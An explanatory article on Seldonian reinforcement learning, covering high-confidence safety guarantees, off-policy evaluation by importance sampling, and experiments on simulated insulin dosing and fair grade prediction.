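# Safe and Seldonian reinforcement learning: high-confidence safety guarantees and their dependence on clean training data

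## Learning a new policy from logged decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. After each decision, the program's surroundings change and it receives a number measuring how good the result was. It uses these numbers to improve its later decisions. Researchers have proposed the technique for dosing anaesthetics, fighting forest fires and choosing which advertisement a website shows. A bad decision rule in such settings can injure someone or waste a lot of money, and most reinforcement learning algorithms don't guarantee that the rule they produce will beat the one it replaces. Seldonian algorithms are designed to provide a guarantee by limiting the probability of returning a solution that breaks the user's constraint. The user chooses the limit, for instance 5%. The guarantee is derived statistically from past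 data, so it can only be as reliable as that data.

### The vocabulary, in one example

A person with type 1 diabetes does not produce enough insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into muscle and liver, and so has to inject some before meals. A bolus calculator, which may be software in an insulin pump or an app on a phone, works out the dose. Too much insulin brings blood sugar dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), with effects that run from sweating and confusion to coma and sometimes death. Too little leaves it too high (hyperglycaemia), which does its damage over the long term. The right dose differs from person to person. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, took the tuning of such a calculator to one patient as a test case. They worked with a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration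 accepts in place of animal trials, and they did not mean their algorithm for direct clinical use. Their calculator follows a simple formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR

The first term corrects a reading that is off target, and the second covers the meal. Someone has to tune CF and CR for each patient. With a reading of 168 mg/dL, the simulations' target of 108 mg/dL, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12 and CR = 10, the formula gives 5 + 6 = 11 units of insulin. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 12 units. This difference matters because, for the simulated patient, a CR of about 10 was close to ideal, while 8.5 led to frequent hypoglycaemia.

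In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the patient's condition at a given moment, though the calculator sees only the glucose reading and the estimate of the meal. The action is the recommended dose. The reward is a number that scores what happens next. Thomas and colleagues scored each minute of the day, giving zero for a reading of exactly 108 mg/dL and otherwise a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 108 and is twice as large below the target as above it. The penalty is about one point for a minute at 68 mg/dL and about half a point for a minute at 148. A trajectory is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards in one episode, which here is one day.

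The return boils a trajectory down to one number. In the insulin simulations it was the plain average of the day's scores. The more general definition adds up the rewards, shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rescales the total so that it lies between 0 and 1:

return = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … − lowest possible sum) / (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

The rescaling is needed because some of the statistical tests work only on nonnegative numbers. It does not change which of two days was better.

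A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A calculator with fixed settings is a policy that assigns probability 1 to a single dose in each state. Learning requires some variation in the settings, because if the patient had always used one pair, the file would hold no evidence about any other. The simulations therefore drew each day's CR and CF at random from ranges that a physician might choose, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the algorithm proposed better ranges inside those.

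The performance of a policy, J(π), is its expected return (many of the papers write ρ(π) instead). The definition uses an expectation because meals vary in size and timing, so the same calculator gives better results on some days than on others. Nobody observes J(π) directly, and it is hard to estimate because the day-to-day variation in returns is large compared with the difference between a good setting and a poor one. To map how the settings performed, Thomas and colleagues simulated 500 days for every pair they plotted. A real patient provides only 365 days of data a year, with one pair of settings used each day.

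### Judging a policy that nobody has run

Suppose the calculator has been running for six months. The file then holds about 180 trajectories, all produced by the policy in use, called the behaviour policy, πb. Someone now proposes a different policy that has never been used, such as one that draws CR from the upper part of the range. This is the evaluation policy, πe. Learning from a fixed file, with no chance to gather new data before the decision, is called the batch setting.

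We could estimate J(πe) by using πe for a few months and averaging the returns, but a bad πe could harm the patient during that time. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) describes the same problem for a disease that is sometimes terminal. Doctors already follow some treatment policy, and data from earlier cases might suggest a better one. He counts the new policy as safe exactly when the evidence guarantees, at a high confidence level, that it will do no worse than the treatment doctors already use.

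So the evidence about πe has to come from days when πb set the doses. Using πb's data to evaluate πe is called off-policy evaluation. On some days πb recommended doses that πe would also favour, and an analyst can use importance weights to count those days more heavily and the others less. Reweighting fails where the policies don't overlap, because if πb never gave a certain dose, the data can't show what that dose would have done.

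A single best estimate of J(πe) is not enough to justify changing policies, because with a month of data a dangerous calculator may look excellent if the meals happened to suit it. The user needs a confidence lower bound, a number computed from the data that exceeds the true J(πe) with probability at most δ. If the bound is above the level the user requires, the new policy may replace the old one. Otherwise, the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the current policy stays. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm lacks this option and returns whichever policy looks best.

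Thomas and colleagues give two reasons why simply raising the penalty for low blood sugar until the algorithm avoids it fails to provide the same protection. First, it is unclear how large the penalty should be, since too small a penalty permits hypoglycaemia and too large a penalty overrides every other aim. Second, with limited data an algorithm can return a policy that scores worse than the old one even when the score includes the penalty. I think the second reason is more serious, because no choice of penalty removes it.

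### What "safe" means

"Safe" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) organizes its survey around five problems. One common meaning is a limit on expected cost. Each action incurs a cost as well as a reward, and the algorithm looks for the best policy whose average total cost stays within a budget. This is usually formalized as a constrained Markov decision process, for which *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites Altman (1999). Other methods aim to prevent accidents while a robot is still learning by trial and error. Others check each action the policy chooses and block or replace any that would be unsafe; *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys and benchmarks methods with provable guarantees. Seldonian reinforcement learning instead promises, with high confidence,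 that a new policy is acceptable when it replaces the old one. This promise does not cover individual doses, so a calculator that passes the test can still produce a day of low blood sugar, as long as it does not make low blood sugar more common on average than before.

These guarantees can be combined, as in the insulin simulations, where the statistical test operated within hard limits set by the physician's ranges for CR and CF. They also require different knowledge. Methods from control theory can keep a system out of forbidden states altogether, but Thomas points out that they typically assume the designer knows a good deal about how the system responds to each action. His own methods assume little about this and rely on data instead. He acknowledges that control-theoretic methods may need less data when a trustworthy model exists.

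Older "probably approximately correct" algorithms offer a similar-looking guarantee. Each is proven to reach, after a bounded number of steps, a policy within some margin ε of the best possible with probability 1 − δ. Thomas objected to the size of the bound. One such algorithm needed roughly 10¹⁷ time steps on a toy problem much like his own four-by-four grid, where his methods found a high-confidence improvement after about 10³. The comparison is a little unfair, since "better than the present policy" is a far weaker claim than "close to the best policy", though the weaker claim is the one that matters first for a patient who already has a working calculator.

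### From advertising to Hari Seldon

The approach grew out of online advertising. For *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) worked with Adobe, whose software chooses advertisements for other companies' websites. They used data from the site of a Fortune 50 company to train a simulator of its visitors. At each step the program received 31 numbers describing a user, chose between two classes of advertisement, and received a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. When it chose at random, only about 0.38% of its decisions earned a click. Most trajectories therefore contained no reward, and an estimate of a new policy's performance could easily be wrong. A company would want to know how far to trust the estimate before switching policies, and the paper gave a method for computing a high-confidence lower bound on the new policy's performance.

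A second 2015 paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turned the bound into a complete learning algorithm. The user sets a minimum performance and a value of δ. The algorithm then searches one part of the data for a promising policy and tests that policy on the rest. According to the paper, its algorithms take a lot of computing and tend to need more data than ordinary ones before they change the policy. The paper also distinguishes "safe" algorithms from "semi-safe" ones, whose guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption. Later papers call semi-safe algorithms quasi-Seldonian. Thomas's dissertation, submitted to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 2015, combined the bound and the learning algorithm.

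All of this early work guarded only against a fall in performance, which is too narrow for insulin. The return trades high blood sugar off against low, so a new calculator could raise the return and still cause more hypoglycaemia. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a 2017 preprint by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, removed this restriction by letting users supply their own measure of undesirable behaviour. It also extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning to machine learning in general. Users only have to recognise harm after the event, without knowing which settings cause it. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a medical researcher who looks through past blood sugar traces and marks those that dip below the threshold.

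*Science* published the peer-reviewed version in November 2019, three years after the first submission. This version added experiments on classification and reinterpreted the 2015 algorithms as special cases that allow only one definition of undesirable behaviour. Both versions explicitly make no claim to prevent harms that the user never thought of.

The 2017 preprint introduced the name "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which share a fictional universe with his robot stories. Thomas explains the choice in UMass Amherst's press release for the *Science* paper, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require certainty that no human will come to harm, and robots that must be certain end up unable to act. In Thomas's telling, Seldon proposes to reason about safety in probabilities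 instead, which fits a method that never offers a 100% guarantee.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* applies the Seldonian framework to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares it with an alternative method that controls a policy's expected risk, whereas Seldonian algorithms give a bound that holds with high probability.

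### When the file is wrong

All of these algorithms assume that their data are accurate. In the insulin case, the data are the glucose readings, the doses and what followed. But a glucose meter can drift, and a patient can skip an injection that the pump has logged or stop taking readings on the worst days. Someone with access to the file can also add days that never happened. The δ in the guarantee accounts for bad luck in the sample, such as a run of days with unusually easy meals, but not for false entries. This leaves open how much protection the guarantee still gives when the records are wrong, and how much error would make it useless.

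## What the guarantee promises

Suppose for the moment that every record in the file is accurate. A Seldonian algorithm then satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, which for the insulin patient is the whole file of logged days. The algorithm, a, takes this data and returns a policy, a(D). The constraint function g gives each policy a number that measures its undesirable behaviour, and a policy is acceptable when that number is 0 or less. δ is the highest probability the user will tolerate that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. With δ = 0.05, the returned policy must be acceptable with probability at least 95%.

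### Where the probability comes from

Chance enters this inequality only through the data, D, which includes any random numbers the algorithm uses. Whether a given calculator makes low blood sugar more common for this patient is a fixed fact, even if nobody knows it. But if the patient had eaten other meals over the same six months, D would have held different numbers and the algorithm might have returned a different policy. Thomas and colleagues explain the guarantee through repetition. If the algorithm were run on each of many complete data sets drawn from the same source, at most about 100δ% of the results should be unacceptable. With δ = 0.05, that allows about 50 unacceptable results from 1,000 alternative versions of those six months.

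The 95% therefore describes the algorithm, just as a defect rate describes a factory rather than any one product it makes. For any fixed policy, the probability of being safe is either 0 or 1, so the more natural requirement that each policy be safe with probability 95% has no useful meaning.

The Seldonian inequality limits the chance of error for the whole procedure, including the search for a policy. Letting the algorithm return any policy that the data support with 95% confidence would not do this, because the algorithm chooses among many policies. Suppose 20 harmful policies each have a 5% chance of looking safe in a given dataset. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one policy looks safe is 64%, and an algorithm that searches for the best-looking policy may well pick it. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 100%.

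The definition of g can include a second probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. For example, the user of a program that classifies tumours as benign or malignant might define g so that a classifier is acceptable only if its probability of a false negative (calling a malignant tumour benign) is at most 0.1%. If the user also sets δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of producing a classifier that meets the 0.1% limit. The 0.1% limits errors on future patients, while the 5% limits the chance that an unlucky sample of training data leads to a classifier that exceeds that limit.

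### Several constraints at once

The inequality is one line of a larger problem, which Thomas and colleagues call a Seldonian optimization problem:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in A,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n

Here A is the set of algorithms under consideration, and f measures how useful an algorithm is, for instance by the expected return of the policies it produces. Each constraint gᵢ has its own tolerance δᵢ. A physician might accept a 5% chance of making hypoglycaemia more common and a 10% chance of raising the total amount of insulin.

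In this problem, the algorithm's designer has to find the best algorithm, rather than the best solution as in ordinary machine learning. The designer works before any user supplies data, and must make the constraints hold for every g that the software lets a user choose. Finding the best such algorithm is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call any algorithm that satisfies the constraints "Seldonian", whether or not it maximises f.

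The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so with two constraints at tolerances of 5% and 10%, the chance that the returned policy breaks at least one could reach 15%. A user who needs both to hold can combine them into one constraint, such as the larger of g₁ and g₂, which is 0 or less only when both are.

If g(π) = J(πb) − J(π), a policy is acceptable when it performs at least as well as the one in use, and the guarantee becomes

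Pr(J(a(D)) ≥ J(πb)) ≥ 1 − δ

The 2015 algorithms handled only constraints of this type. These constraints are the easiest to use because the reward already defines performance, so the user doesn't need to specify anything else.

### How a user defines g

Nobody can write down g(π) for each policy directly, because that would require knowing how every policy behaves. The reinforcement learning algorithm in the *Science* paper asks the user for something easier, a score r′ for a trajectory that has already happened. It then uses

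g(π) = E[r′(H) | πb] − E[r′(H) | π]

where H is a trajectory and E is the expected value under the policy named after the bar. The simplest score is −1 for a day on which something undesirable happened and 0 for any other day. If πb leads to a hypoglycaemic episode on 10% of days and π on 8%, then g(π) = −0.10 + 0.08 = −0.02, and π is acceptable. If π leads to episodes on 12% of days, g(π) is +0.02 and π is not.

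In their main insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a graded score that kept the reward's penalty for readings below the target but dropped its penalty for readings above. They called the average of this score the prevalence of low blood sugar. When they repeated the experiment with a cruder score, the fraction of the day at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data before it returned a policy. They think this is probably because the cruder score is zero for most readings and so carries less information. A physician may still prefer the cruder score because it is easier to explain.

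For classifiers, the user can type a formula instead. UMass Amherst gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the difference between the false negative rates for men and women to ten percentage points. The algorithm estimates each rate from the data and combines the uncertainties in these estimates into a bound on the whole expression.

### No Solution Found

Sometimes an algorithm has nothing acceptable to return. The user's requirements may be impossible to meet together. For example, if two groups of job applicants differ in average aptitude, a predictor can't have both the same average prediction and the same average error for each group. Or the requirements may be reasonable, but there is too little data to reach the confidence the user wants. An algorithm that had to return a policy in these cases could not keep its guarantee.

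The formal remedy is to add No Solution Found (NSF) to the possible outputs and stipulate that gᵢ(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint, so that NSF always counts as acceptable. This makes sense for the insulin patient, who keeps the present calculator, but less sense where no earlier policy exists and someone must decide anyway. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable in such cases. Even with a policy in place, NSF protects the patient only from a change for the worse, so a patient whose present calculator is bad is left with it.

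Because returning NSF counts as satisfying every constraint, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF is Seldonian at every δ. Only the objective f penalizes it. To judge a real algorithm, a user therefore also needs to know how often it returns a policy and how much data it needs to do so. An NSF result also doesn't show why the algorithm returned no policy. Thomas and colleagues list as an open problem how an algorithm could report whether the constraints conflict or the dataset is merely too small.

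### What "quasi-Seldonian" concedes

Proving the inequality requires a bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average. Some bounds hold for almost any distribution, but they are loose and require a lot of data. Others, such as those based on Student's t-test, are much tighter but rely on an assumption that is only roughly true, usually that the sample average is normally distributed. An algorithm that relies on such an assumption is called quasi-Seldonian, and its error rate is only approximately limited to δ.

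Thomas and colleagues measured the difference on synthetic data about job applicants. The task was to predict aptitude from a résumé score while keeping the average prediction errors for two groups within 0.1 of each other, with δ = 0.05. The Seldonian version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a predictor more than half the time. The quasi-Seldonian version needed around 10,000, and the rate at which it broke the 0.1 limit still stayed below 5% over 200 trials. A thirtyfold reduction in the data required can determine whether the method is usable for a single diabetic patient, who adds only one day of data per day.

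The drawback of an approximate test such as the t-test is that the user has to trust an assumption that may be badly wrong in a particular case. Thomas and colleagues point out that medical research relies on the same kind of test, and they ask designers to state their assumptions openly. They also say that a designer may not call a t-test algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only to normally distributed averages, because the averages in real problems are never exactly normal.

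### The insulin experiment

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested on the simulated patient was itself quasi-Seldonian, since it used t-tests. They gave it 27 alternatives to the physician's ranges for CR and CF, each a rectangle inside the original one with a quarter of its area. The constraint was that the prevalence of low blood sugar must not rise, with δ = 0.05. Because there were so few alternatives, the algorithm tested all of them on the whole file, with a stricter confidence level for each test to correct for the number of tests. It then chose the passing alternative with the highest estimated return.

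For comparison, they ran the same algorithm without the constraint. This version estimated the return of all 27 alternatives and chose the one with the highest estimate, using a reward that already penalised low blood sugar. Both versions received files covering between 5 and 365 days, and they ran 200 trials with different random meals.

The standard version always returned a new policy, and with short files it often returned one that made low blood sugar more common. The quasi-Seldonian version began to return policies with about one month of data and always returned one with five months. In none of the trials did it increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. (Thomas and colleagues had reported three to six months of data in the 2017 preprint.)

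The quasi-Seldonian version's caution caused little delay. The standard version needed roughly 75 days of data before at least 95% of its policies were safe, and the quasi-Seldonian version began to return policies frequently at about the same point. In this experiment, it withheld new policies mostly during periods when they would have been risky.

The physician's ranges included settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia, and the standard version operated inside the same ranges, so the ranges were not the main reason the algorithm avoided harmful policies. It helped that the team reduced the noise in its estimates with a second, deliberately inaccurate model of the patient, whose own best settings would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia. Without this model, the algorithm sometimes returned a harmful policy, though well under 5% of the time.

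Zero violations in 200 trials is good evidence that the true rate for this patient and this file length is below 5%, since a rate above about 1.5% would probably have produced at least one. The follow-up on all ten simulated adults is weaker evidence. The violation rate stayed under the limit for each of them, but there were only 32 trials per patient and constraint, and even zero violations in 32 trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The data in all of these trials were also ideal, because the simulator supplied a blood glucose value for every minute of every day, which no real patient's file contains.

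### The grade experiment

The second set of experiments used real data on 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's grade point average over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were on average too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the two average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. Thomas and colleagues ran their quasi-Seldonian regression algorithms with the gap constrained to at most 0.05, and the resulting gaps were between 0.01 and 0.03. The predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

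Like a penalty for low blood sugar, a penalty for unfairness added to ordinary regression worked only when its weight was right. The gap stayed at 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and fell to 0.04 with a weight of 1.

This comparison shows that the constraint has an effect, but it hardly tests the 5%. The team trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, so any two training sets were almost identical. For testing the guarantee, all these runs are close to a single draw of D.

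The classification experiment is a better test. The algorithms predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature. For each definition and training set size, the team drew 250 random training sets and checked the resulting classifiers on other students.

| Definition of fairness | What it compares between men and women | Limit used |
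|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the rates of positive predictions | At least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Difference in the rates of positive predictions | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Differences in both false negative and false positive rates | Tolerance of 0.35 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.20 |

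The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition of fairness and every size of training set, while standard classifiers usually exceeded it. Thomas and colleagues also tested two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, and each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition.

Part of that comparison is uneven, because Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact and Fairlearn was not designed to enforce it. Failures on definitions a method doesn't target are weak evidence against either method. Stronger evidence comes from their failures on the definitions they do target. With small training sets, Fairness Constraints often violated disparate impact and Fairlearn often violated demographic parity. Fairlearn computes an upper bound on how unfair its classifier might be, but does not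 use it to decide whether to return the classifier. Thomas and colleagues suggest that this bound could be a component of a Seldonian algorithm.

In exchange for their reliability, the Seldonian classifiers often returned NSF and were sometimes less accurate when training sets were small. With enough data, their accuracy was comparable to that of the best alternatives.

### When a policy does come back

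A user who receives a new policy will naturally read δ = 0.05 as a 5% chance that this policy is harmful. The guarantee does not imply that. It limits the probability of a combined event, in which the algorithm returns a policy and the policy is unacceptable:

Pr(returned and unacceptable) = Pr(returned) × Pr(unacceptable, given returned)

An algorithm that returns NSF in 96% of runs and a harmful policy in the other 4% meets δ = 0.05, even though every policy it returns is harmful. The share of harmful policies among those returned can be as high as δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. For δ = 0.05, this limit is 5% if the algorithm returns a policy in every run, 10% if it does so in half of runs, and 50% if it does so in one run out of ten.

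This can happen without a perverse algorithm, for the same reason that a positive result in screening for a rare disease is often a false alarm. Suppose a clinic runs the algorithm for 1,000 patients. For 950 of them the candidate is slightly harmful, and about 48 of these candidates (5%) pass the test by luck. The other 50 patients have a good candidate, and 25 of those (half) pass. Roughly two thirds of the clinic's 73 or so new policies are then harmful, even though the algorithm has made a harmful change for fewer than 5% of its patients.

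A regulator may care about the overall figure, since it limits how many patients end up worse off. A patient who has just received a new calculator would want to know the chance that this one is harmful. That chance depends on how often good candidates come up, which the guarantee does not specify. The danger is greatest when data are scarce and the algorithm seldom returns a policy. In the insulin experiment, the algorithm returned no harmful policy at any file length.

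### Repeated improvements

The guarantee covers one run of the algorithm, but a patient who uses the calculator for years would want to update it many times, and each update is another run. Over k runs, the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy at least once can be as high as min{1, kδ}.

The 2015 paper *High Confidence Policy Improvement* printed this bound as min{1, 2δ}, which would mean the risk stops growing after the second run. Thomas (2017) corrected the formula in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* and credited a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, with finding the mistake. The correct version had already appeared in Thomas's dissertation.

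With δ = 0.05 and monthly updates, the bound on the risk of at least one failure reaches 60% after a year and 100% after 20 months, when it no longer guarantees anything. The true risk may be smaller, because the bound adds up the risks of the separate runs. If the runs were independent, the bound after k runs would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 46% after a year. But the runs share training data, and Thomas left open whether this smaller bound still holds.

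A user who knows the number of updates in advance can divide δ by that number. With twelve updates and a total risk of 5%, each update is allowed a risk of about 0.4% and therefore needs more data. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences (bounds that remain valid while data keep arriving) might make it feasible to build an algorithm whose total risk stays below δ however often it runs, but they leave this to future work.

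When the safety test is repeated and g compares each new policy with the current one, a harmful policy that passes becomes the standard for the next comparison. A later policy can then pass even though it is worse than the original. A fixed minimum level of performance avoids this drift.

### Harms outside the constraint

The insulin experiment also shows that a harm left out of g can get worse. The constraint covered only low blood sugar. The algorithm satisfied it and shortened the time the patient spent with low blood sugar, but it often increased the time at or above 180 mg/dL. Within the physician's ranges, any change of settings that reduced one problem made the other worse.

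Thomas and colleagues then ran the experiment again with the constraint on high blood sugar instead. They had checked that each of the 27 alternatives would either break the new constraint or lower the expected return. The algorithm returned NSF in every trial. Both results are correct under the guarantee's definition, and they differ only because the user specified a different constraint.

Reducing one harm does not always worsen the other. When the team started from a much worse range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar even though it constrained only low blood sugar. A user won't know beforehand whether this will happen. Adding constraints helps with the harms the user thinks of, but it requires more data and makes NSF more frequent.

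### A promise about averages instead

*Conformal Policy Control* offers a different guarantee for a similar situation. It also starts with a policy in use and a new one that nobody has tried. A loss measures each action's violation of the constraint, for example 1 for a false medical claim and 0 for a true one, and the user sets α, the highest acceptable average loss. The central theorem then states that

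E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the method's choice of policy shifts when one record in its data changes. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the average loss is at most 0.24.

The average covers both the situations the policy will encounter and the data used to choose it, so good and bad draws of the data can offset each other. Suppose one data set in ten leads to a policy that always violates the constraint, and the other nine lead to policies that violate it 11% of the time. The average violation rate is just under 20%, so the procedure satisfies α = 0.2. But it would not satisfy a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.05 that defines an acceptable policy as one with a violation rate of at most 20%. That guarantee allows an unacceptable policy at most 5% of the time, and this procedure returns one 10% of the time.

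The Seldonian guarantee doesn't limit how bad a policy may be in the 5% of cases where it allows an unacceptable one. If the loss can't exceed 1 and an acceptable policy loses at most 0.2, the average loss is at most 0.24 (95% of cases at 0.2 and 5% at 1). If a single failure can be catastrophic, a user might prefer to limit the average severity of failures as well as their frequency.

The methods also act differently when the evidence is mixed. A Seldonian algorithm returns either its candidate or NSF. Conformal policy control blends the old and new policies by limiting how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old one does. It starts with a strict limit and relaxes it step by step while the estimated loss, with an allowance for uncertainty, stays below α. The result therefore moves from the old policy toward the new one as the evidence improves. This method requires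 an old policy whose average loss is already known to be at most α. The Seldonian insulin test does not, because it only checks that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

The theorem applies to exact weights on the past data, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. The tested version therefore resembles a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, in that a proof covers an idealised procedure and experiments support the practical one. The method kept violations under control in these experiments. In a task of designing protein-like sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became unusable, and moderate limits on the risk slightly improved the final designs because fewer attempts were wasted.

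A method that guarantees only an average can be much less cautious than one with a high-probability guarantee. In the same paper's test on medical question answering, a program had to remove false claims from a language model's answers. A related method with a guarantee on the average kept more of the true claims than Learn Then Test, which has a high-probability guarantee, and both stayed within the permitted rate of false claims.

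The paper describes its guarantee as suited to deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population, and less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. For stronger guarantees, it refers to Thomas and colleagues. The Seldonian inequality does not cover single actions either. Its advantage is that a lucky choice of policy for one patient cannot make up for a harmful choice for another. That matters more to a single patient with an insulin pump than to a company that runs the same procedure thousands of times and can accept the average result.

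## How the safety test works

An algorithm can satisfy the Seldonian inequality in more than one way. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues set out a design with five steps:

1. Split the logged trajectories into two parts, one fifth for candidate selection and four fifths for the safety test.
2. Search the first part for a single promising policy, the candidate πe.
3. Multiply the return of each held-out trajectory by its importance weight.
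4. Compute a confidence lower bound on J(πe) from these weighted returns.
5. If the bound is at least J(πb), return πe. Otherwise, return NSF.

### Why the candidate needs fresh data

Testing many policies on the same data and returning any that passes can raise the error rate far above δ, as the example of the 20 harmful policies showed. Testing only the best policy found by a search doesn't help if the search used the same data. Suppose 100 policies perform equally well, and the errors in their estimated performance are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the 100 estimates will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, while a t-test with δ = 0.05 allows for only about 1.6. Thomas tried this shortcut in preliminary experiments and found that it made far too many errors. He compares it to forming a scientific hypothesis from a set of data and then testing it on the same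 data.

Splitting the file solves this problem. The algorithm chooses its candidate before it uses the safety data, so the luck that made the candidate look good in the first part does not carry over. It then uses the safety data for a single test of that policy, which keeps the error rate at or below δ. This is true however the algorithm found the candidate, although a poor search leads to more NSF results.

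The drawback is that a fifth of the file does not count towards the test. The insulin experiment avoided this by using the whole file to test every candidate against a stricter standard. This works for a short list of candidates but not for a search over a continuous range of policies.

### Importance sampling

Both parts of the algorithm have to estimate J(πe) from trajectories that πb produced. Let τ be a trajectory, R(τ) its return, and Pr(τ | π) the probability that policy π produces it. The performance of πe is then

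J(πe) = Σ Pr(τ | πe) × R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(τ | πb) leaves the total unchanged:

J(πe) = Σ Pr(τ | πb) × [Pr(τ | πe) / Pr(τ | πb)] × R(τ)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. The second line is an average over trajectories from πb, and the file contains a sample of those. Multiplying a logged return by its weight therefore gives an unbiased estimate of J(πe), meaning that its expected value is J(πe). Averaging the weighted returns over the file gives the importance sampling (IS) estimate.

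The weight might seem impossible to compute, because the probability of a trajectory depends on the patient's body as well as on the policy. But the body contributes the same factors to the top and the bottom of the ratio (the chance of the starting state, of each later state and of each reward), so they cancel. Only the policies' own probabilities remain:

w = [πe(a₁ | s₁) / πb(a₁ | s₁)] × [πe(a₂ | s₂) / πb(a₂ | s₂)] × …

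with one factor for each decision in the trajectory. The method therefore needs no model of the patient. It does need the probability with which πb chose each logged action.

The derivation also assumes that πb sometimes takes every action that πe might take. If it doesn't, the IS estimate counts the missing trajectories as zero. Because the rescaled returns are never negative, the estimate is then too low on average, and Thomas proves that a lower bound based on it remains valid. The algorithm may therefore reject a good policy for lack of evidence, but the missing trajectories don't make it more likely to accept a bad one.

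### A choice between two doses

In a simple example, a treatment involves one decision, a high or low dose, and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The current policy, πb, gives the high dose 20% of the time. The candidate policy, πe, would give it 80% of the time. A high-dose record has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a low-dose record has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

In case A, the high dose succeeds 60% of the time and the low dose 40%. The candidate is better:

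J(πb) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

J(πe) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

On average, 12% of the records are high-dose successes, with a weighted return of 4. Another 32% are low-dose successes, with a weighted return of 0.25, and the failures all count as 0. The expected weighted return is 0.12 × 4 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.56, which equals J(πe) even though no one was treated using πe.

In case B, the success rates are swapped, so the high dose succeeds 40% of the time and the low dose 60%. J(πb) is then 0.56 and J(πe) is 0.44, so the algorithm should keep the current policy.

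### Weighted importance sampling

The IS estimate is right on average but can be far off in a small file. Suppose the file in case A has ten records, and by chance five are high doses (three successes) and five are low doses (two successes). The weighted returns add to 12.5, so the IS estimate is 1.25, which is impossible for a success rate. If all ten records happen to be low doses, with four successes, the estimate is 0.1.

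Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

IS = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

WIS = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

For the same two files, WIS gives 0.59 and 0.40, much closer to the true 0.56. Its estimates always stay between 0 and 1 because an unusually large weight raises the denominator along with the numerator.

This stability introduces a bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and WIS equals the logged return, so on average it estimates J(πb) (Brunskill, 2019, *Lecture 15*). As records accumulate, the average weight approaches 1 and the bias fades, if πb can take every action that πe might take. Without this overlap, WIS can stay wrong however many records are added. In Thomas's example, πe would fail half the time but πb never takes the action that fails, so WIS converges to 1 although the true value is 0.5.

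An exact test can't use weighted importance sampling (WIS), because the usual proofs require an average of independent, unbiased values. But WIS is well suited to comparing candidates, where accuracy matters more than a guarantee. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) combined WIS with predictions from a learned model of the environment, again accepting some bias. In their simulations, the average squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier methods.

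### Choosing the candidate

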